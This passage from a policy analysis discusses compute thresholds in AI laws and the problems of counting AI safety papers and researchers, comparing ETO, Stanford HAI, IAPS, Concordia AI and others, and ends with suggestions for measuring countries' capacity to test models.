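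Davidson (2026) writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones, which limits this problem. In his made-up example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. To the extent that this holds, the largest developers gain most from new methods, and a list of who has the most compute remains a fair guide to who is ahead. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could still become outdated, because developers just below it would gain almost as much as those just above it.

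Distillation gets around a compute threshold more directly. A company could spend 3 × 10²⁶ operations training a large model, then use its outputs to train a smaller one with 2 × 10²⁵. The smaller model might be nearly as capable at some tasks but would fall far below California's threshold. New York's original $5 million clause addressed this case, so removing it reduced the law's coverage. But the clause would have been hard for outsiders to enforce, because they would have needed to know both what the smaller model cost and whose outputs it was trained on.

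Regulators can test a model's capabilities directly only once the model exists. These tests are also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Capability tests are better used as a second stage, after a compute threshold. Anthropic's draft bill would reportedly let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Under that design, a compute threshold that is too low mostly creates paperwork, so the government can err on the low side.

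Pretraining loss is another possible basis for a threshold. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan's data show that models with nearly the same loss can differ in capability, so loss would make a poor limit by itself. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment risks of its own. A compute total that includes all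 later training, like California's, at least doesn't create that incentive.

Lawmakers could also regulate developers instead of models. A Michigan bill uses spending instead of a compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. This would cover a company that a compute threshold can miss because it trains many efficient models but never does one enormous run. Spending is no easier for outsiders to see than compute, but a company's accountants already record it. Anthropic has proposed that developers also report how they divide their compute between uses, which would let a regulator see a large research effort that hasn't yet produced a large model.

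Regular revision is the simplest remedy, and both the EU and California provide for it. The EU's AI Office can raise or lower its compute threshold. California's Department of Technology reviews its definitions every year and can recommend changes to the legislature. Under its published criteria, the department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is simple and lets developers know in advance whether the law will apply, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. California was also preparing further rules in November 2026, when the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards.

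The hard part of revising a threshold is deciding whether to raise or lower it. Kumar and Manning's forecast is a reason to raise it, since regulators may not be able to handle 165 models. But algorithmic progress lets each year's models do more with the same compute, which is a reason to lower it. Lowering it would cover still more models, many of them from companies far from the frontier. The best compromise seems to be a low compute threshold for basic reporting, with stricter duties for developers that also exceed a revenue or spending threshold. California already has the stricter duties, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the state's compute threshold is too high for basic reporting.

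### What paper counts can add

Papers are most useful to a regulator as an early sign that a company is approaching a compute threshold. A regulator who waited for a model to cross 10²⁵ FLOP would have had no reason to look at DeepSeek in 2024, but one who followed new technical reports on training large models could have asked the company about its plans.

Reports also improve the compute estimates, because they often include the parameter counts and dataset sizes that many of Epoch AI's high-precision figures rely on. A regulator could record these details for every new report and keep a list of developers within, say, a factor of five of the threshold. That margin matches the upper end of the error in Epoch AI's benchmark estimates, so few companies whose models are public would cross the threshold unnoticed.

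Counts by topic might also help a regulator decide when to review a threshold. A sharp rise in papers on distillation or efficient training would be a reason to check whether the threshold still covers the intended models, though paper counts wouldn't measure how much compute the new methods save. To estimate those savings, the regulator would need to compare models with similar capabilities from different years.

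Paper counts can't determine where to set a compute threshold, because the number of papers a group publishes has no stable relation to the compute it uses. Aiken and colleagues found more than 58,000 papers on developing language models, while Epoch AI could find 33 models of any kind trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP. A university department might write hundreds of those papers without training a model near the threshold. Companies that do train models above it publish selectively, and a legal test based on publication would give them another reason to stop publishing.

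## Counting safety research and the people who do it

Governments and funders also use paper counts to judge how much work goes into AI safety, which broadly means keeping AI systems from causing harm. They often want to know what percentage of AI research is about safety. That figure depends on what counts as safety research and what counts as AI research.

Suppose an analyst has found 30,000 safety papers and divides them by three of the totals from the comparison of CSET's methods.

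| AI papers in total | How CSET selected them | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 million | Research clusters | 1.7% |
| 2.72 million | Field scores | 1.1% |
| 5 million | Any of four methods | 0.6% |

The safety papers are the same in every row, but the largest share is almost three times the smallest. An official could quote the top row to show progress or the last row to show neglect.

The numerator of the safety share also depends on how AI research is defined, because ETO counts an article as safety research only if its AI classifier has already accepted it. A stricter classifier would therefore remove some safety articles too. The rule is sensible because it ensures that every safety article is part of the total. Dividing safety papers from law and philosophy journals by a total for computer science would not give a share, since the total would not include those papers.

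Even a careful count can leave the denominator unclear. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers, or 12.5 percent, are about safety and reliability. But its table lists 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers as "all" generative AI research, a total of only 8,261. That is exactly 1,178 fewer than 9,439, so the row probably leaves out the safety papers. Anyone who used 8,261 as the denominator would get 14.3 percent.

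An average over several years can also hide a trend. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research from 2018 to 2023. The number of safety articles grew by 312 percent, or about fourfold, over that period. The AI Index's editions show that all AI research grew less than threefold in the eleven years to 2021, so safety's yearly share almost certainly rose.

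### Five counts of different things

ETO's definition of AI safety research covers work to make AI systems perform as intended with few harmful side effects in real conditions. It includes robustness (whether a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs), explainability, bias, and alignment with human values and intentions. It leaves out most privacy-preserving machine learning, general arguments about ethics, and bibliometric studies of safety research. A paper on making an AI system follow utilitarian values would probably count, but one arguing that utilitarianism is the best theory would not.

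Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index counts "responsible AI" papers at six conferences, using keywords for privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is much narrower. It covers only technical work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that could reduce large-scale accidents or misuse. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), from the safety organisation Concordia AI, counts Chinese technical papers on the safety of frontier AI.

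| Count | Method | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Trained classifier, English-language AI articles | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 articles |
| Stanford HAI | Keywords, six conferences | 2025 | 1,521 papers |
| Strauss and colleagues | Language model labels, five companies and six US universities | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 papers |
| Delaney and colleagues | Company websites and arXiv title search, then reading | January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 papers |
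| *The State of AI Safety in China* | Chinese technical papers on frontier safety | Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 papers a month |

ETO's total in the table follows from its US figures, 11,829 articles and a 21 percent share.

To build the classifier, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each article as safety research or not. They wrote 83 simple rules, mostly keyword matches, and used them to roughly label these articles and 15,000 others. A model trained on the rough labels had 73.1 percent precision and 79.8 percent recall against the staff's judgements.

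People found the boundary hard to draw as well. When colleagues relabeled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the original label 75 percent of the time. If both sets of readers accepted a similar share of articles, chance alone would produce at least 50 percent agreement, so Cohen's kappa was at most about 0.5.

Precision may be lower across the whole corpus than in the test, as with CSET's AI classifier. Here, that is because ETO took some of the marked articles from safety-relevant conferences and workshops. ETO's figures imply more than 2 million AI articles, so wrongly counting 1 percent of them as safety research would add over 20,000 to the safety count.

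Stanford HAI found that responsible AI made up roughly 8 percent of the papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025, about four times ETO's share. The shares may differ partly because selective conferences have a different mix of subjects from the wider literature, and because Stanford HAI also counts privacy research. But Stanford HAI's keywords probably miss some relevant work, since they matched only 67 percent of the papers at FAccT, a conference devoted to fairness, accountability and transparency.

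The counts for the four topics also can't be added to get the total number of papers, because one paper can belong to several topics. In 2025, security and safety had 641 papers, fairness 462, transparency 405 and privacy 248. These sum to 1,756, which is 235 more than the actual number of papers.

### The shifting lead between countries

ETO has published three sets of country shares, each covering six years, the first in *The state of global AI safety research*. "Top-cited" means the most cited 10 percent of safety articles from each year.

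| Years | US share | Chinese share | US share, top-cited | Chinese share, top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The US share almost halved, even though neighbouring periods overlap by five years. Much of the drop must come from changes in the data. The number of articles with US authors fell from about 13,500 in 2018–2023 to 11,829 in 2019–2024. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the count, since US output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024.

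The most likely cause is that ETO rebuilt its affiliation data in 2025. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, the new process added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, which lowered some publication counts. ETO also removed Web of Science, losing about 7 percent of its publications. The announcement doesn't mention safety articles, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

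ETO played down an earlier change. When it published the 2018–2023 figures, it wrote that US authors of top-cited articles had slipped "a couple percentage points" relative to European ones. By its own figures, the US share had fallen from 58 to 44 percent and Europe's had risen from 15 to 17 percent, narrowing the gap by 16 points.

Growth rates within one release are safer to compare. In the latest release, Chinese output grew by 365 percent between 2019 and 2024, far faster than US output. The United States still had 1.7 times as many articles as China over the whole period.

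Stanford HAI's conference count shows a much more sudden change. In 2024 it credited the United States with 788 responsible AI papers and China with 322. In 2025 the United States had 394 and China 812, although the total number of papers rose by only 19 percent. Stanford HAI calls this consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall, but China has held that lead for years, so it can't explain a reversal within one year. The new US figure is also exactly half the old one, which may be a coincidence but is a good reason to check the affiliation data before concluding that China has overtaken the United States in safety research.

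China would still lead in the 2025 figures without the privacy papers. Even if all 248 had Chinese authors and none had US authors, removing them would leave China ahead by 564 to 394.

### Who gains from a broader definition

A broader definition of safety research tends to raise universities' share of the count. Strauss and colleagues include research on systems already in use as well as on models before release, and 795 of the 1,178 papers they counted came from universities. Universities also did most of the research on ethics and bias. By citations, however, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each rank above all six universities in the study, largely because of their work on alignment and testing.

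The balance varies by topic. The next table uses fractional counting by author.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 to 1 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 to 1 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4 to 1 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 to 1 |

Counting work on misinformation or medicine as safety research raises the universities' share, while counting work on factual errors would probably raise the companies' share. Including privacy and security raises Google DeepMind's share in particular, since it publishes enough on them to stand out in the paper counts.

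Counting robustness and explainability research on every kind of AI system adds other companies. ETO credits IBM with 241 safety articles, Amazon with 194 and the German engineering company Robert Bosch with 93. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among its top ten companies. If the definition covered only research on the most capable general models, both would probably rank well above Bosch.

Poor coverage also lowers their counts. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources, and had to collect them from the company's website. Their own dataset undercounts OpenAI's citations. It includes only an earlier version of the main paper on training models with human feedback, and records no citations for it. The main paper has about 13,000 citations, and adding these would raise OpenAI's citation total for generative AI from 17,709 to more than 30,000.

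A narrow definition greatly reduces the Chinese count. ETO's count averages 94 articles a month over six years, about six times Concordia AI's figure for frontier safety. The gap was probably larger in 2024, because ETO's monthly count had been growing. Concordia AI's figure is now old, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced a new edition of the report in July 2026.

### Broad or narrow?

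Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh defend the broad view most fully in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research. They argue that tying AI safety to existential risk (the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity or its future) excludes researchers who work on safety for other reasons. They say it may also mislead the public about what the field does and turn people who doubt the existential risk against safety measures in general. They found plenty of practical work on current systems, including work on robustness and interpretability, and they see this work as continuing older engineering traditions.

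When ETO's researchers at Georgetown adopted a broad definition of AI safety, Semafor reported that some people in the field had criticized the widening of the term and others had praised it. A funder worried about catastrophes has a practical reason to object, because a total as large as 56,000 articles can make neglected problems look well covered. Delaney and colleagues, for example, found one paper on deliberately building small examples of deceptive or otherwise misaligned models to study, and none on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another or on controlling models that may not share their developer's aims.

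Strauss and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that companies concentrate on models before release and neglect what happens once people use them. Only 4 percent of the company papers and 6 percent of the university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

Both complaints are about the mix of topics, so publishing counts by topic would address much of each. People would still disagree about which topics deserve more money, but they could argue from the same figures. Separate counts also avoid treating all the papers as contributions to a single goal. Stanford HAI reports that training methods meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as privacy, have often made another worse.

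### When safety work tracks capability

Some safety research mainly makes models more capable, and counting by topic doesn't separate it from the rest. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rose with capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

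Such a benchmark may still be useful despite the correlation, because a more knowledgeable model may really give its users fewer false answers. But if scores improve whenever models become more capable, extra safety funding may add little. The benchmarks most useful to a funder are those on which capable models still do badly.

The same ambiguity affects counts of papers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more useful. Delaney and colleagues put 31 of their 80 papers under improving human feedback. An analyst who treated all 31 as capability research would cut the three companies' total to 49. That would probably go too far, since some of these papers study how people can supervise models that know more than they do. Delaney and colleagues accept that there is no clear line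 between safety and capability research.

ETO's definition offers some protection because it treats papers that rely heavily on benchmark gains as less likely to be about safety. But this rule could also exclude good robustness research, since researchers often have to show its value by improving a test score.

### What lab paper counts miss

Besides the competitive reasons described earlier, companies may hold back safety work because it could show attackers which defences to defeat, as Delaney and colleagues mention. Sometimes researchers don't want to spend the time writing a paper.

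Even published work is easy to miss. The original version of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* included 61 papers because a coding error had excluded relevant arXiv papers. Correcting the error raised the total by almost a third. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, calls counting papers crude because it ignores their quality and can leave out valuable work in other formats.

In the discussion of that post, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team estimated that the study had missed about half of the team's output. Conmy listed papers the search had missed and two blog posts similar in quality to Anthropic updates that the study had counted. One of the study's authors replied that the search covered papers linked from company websites and arXiv papers with certain words in their titles. The Anthropic updates counted because Anthropic labeled them a paper on its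 website, which means a company can raise its count by changing a label.

The count also can't show how the labs compare with outside researchers. One commenter guessed that outside researchers had published more than 90 papers on unlearning (removing dangerous abilities from a model) alone. The three companies had published two. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, thought outside research had probably produced more safety progress in total, but called paper counts a poor way to settle the question.

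### Counting the people

Headcounts can include people who don't publish. According to one public estimate from 2025, the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in other safety work, such as policy and advocacy. A full-time equivalent is one person's full working time, so five people who each spend one day a week on safety count as one. For the technical estimate, the author made an informed guess for each of about 70 organisations, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

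These 600 people can't have written most of ETO's safety articles. ETO counts about 9,400 a year, so each person would have to write about 16 to produce them all. The headcount centres on dedicated safety organisations and teams, while ETO also counts articles by engineers and professors who may never describe themselves as safety researchers. Dividing the number of articles by the headcount therefore wouldn't measure productivity.

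Readers of the headcount soon found errors. One organisation appeared twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. The headcount listed 30 people at Google DeepMind, but a reader thought that its safety team had more than 40. Another pointed out that estimates for past years rose whenever the author revised them, and suggested that the true current figure might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the headcount's. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. The author attributed part of the revision to a change of method and the inclusion of more organisations.

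The estimated growth rate for technical staff, 21 percent a year, is less reliable than the estimated total because the author assumed that every organisation had always been its current size. The rate therefore includes growth from new organisations but not growth within existing ones. If one organisation grew from 4 researchers in 2015 to 40 in 2025, and another opened in 2025 with 20, the real total would have risen from 4 to 60, but this method would show a rise from 40 to 60.

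Part-time work is the largest source of uncertainty in counting safety work inside companies. If 1,000 engineers at a lab each spent 5 percent of their time on safety, they would add 50 full-time equivalents, more than the headcount's total for Google DeepMind, but none of those engineers would appear on a safety team's page. A company could make its safety staff look larger by moving the people who filter chatbot answers into a department with "safety" in its name.

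### From papers to usable capacity

A government may need to know whether anyone can test a new model before its release. That requires skilled people, access to the model and enough computing power, and a country can publish hundreds of safety papers without having all three. It can also do safety work that produces few papers. Concordia AI describes a Chinese registration process that tests generative AI for prohibited content and discrimination, among other things. Concordia AI's database listed more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations by the end of 2024, and at least three government-backed institutions had published tests for frontier models. These are better evidence that a country can test models than a count of explainability articles.

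Several measures would come closer to capacity than papers do.

| Measure | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time equivalents by topic | Where people spend their time | Employers decide which work is safety |
| Computing power for safety research | Whether staff can experiment on large models | Some experiments also improve capability |
| Outside testers with access to unreleased models | Who could examine a model before release | Access may be too limited to be useful |
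| Evaluations that another team has repeated | Whether results hold up | Teams may choose easy tests |
| Safety methods used in released models | Whether research reaches users | Developers may not disclose them |

The people who hold the most useful data have reasons to keep it private. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give approved researchers access to records of how deployed systems behave, with legal protection for those who share and study them. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, one measure of voluntary disclosure, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

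Counts of harm are hard to interpret as an alternative measure. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but more people were using AI, and the database relies on editors and favours English-language news. The increase is therefore weak evidence that safety research is failing, though researchers can learn from individual incidents which problems to study.

The most useful figure for a funder is probably the number of full-time equivalents working on each topic, collected by asking organisations directly and including part-time staff. Papers can then show what those people produce. ETO offers its safety labels as an addition to OpenAlex, so a funder can start with the labelled articles, sort them into its own topics and read a sample of each. Delaney and colleagues suggest looking for work that companies have little incentive to do, and name misaligned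 test models, interactions between AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start. Their data end in July 2024, so a funder should check whether these gaps still exist before paying to fill them.

A government should hold a practice run. It could give its own testers and outside groups two weeks to test a model they haven't seen, and record how many people take part, how much computing power they use and which planned tests they finish. Repeating this every year with a newer model would show whether the country's testers are keeping up with new models.
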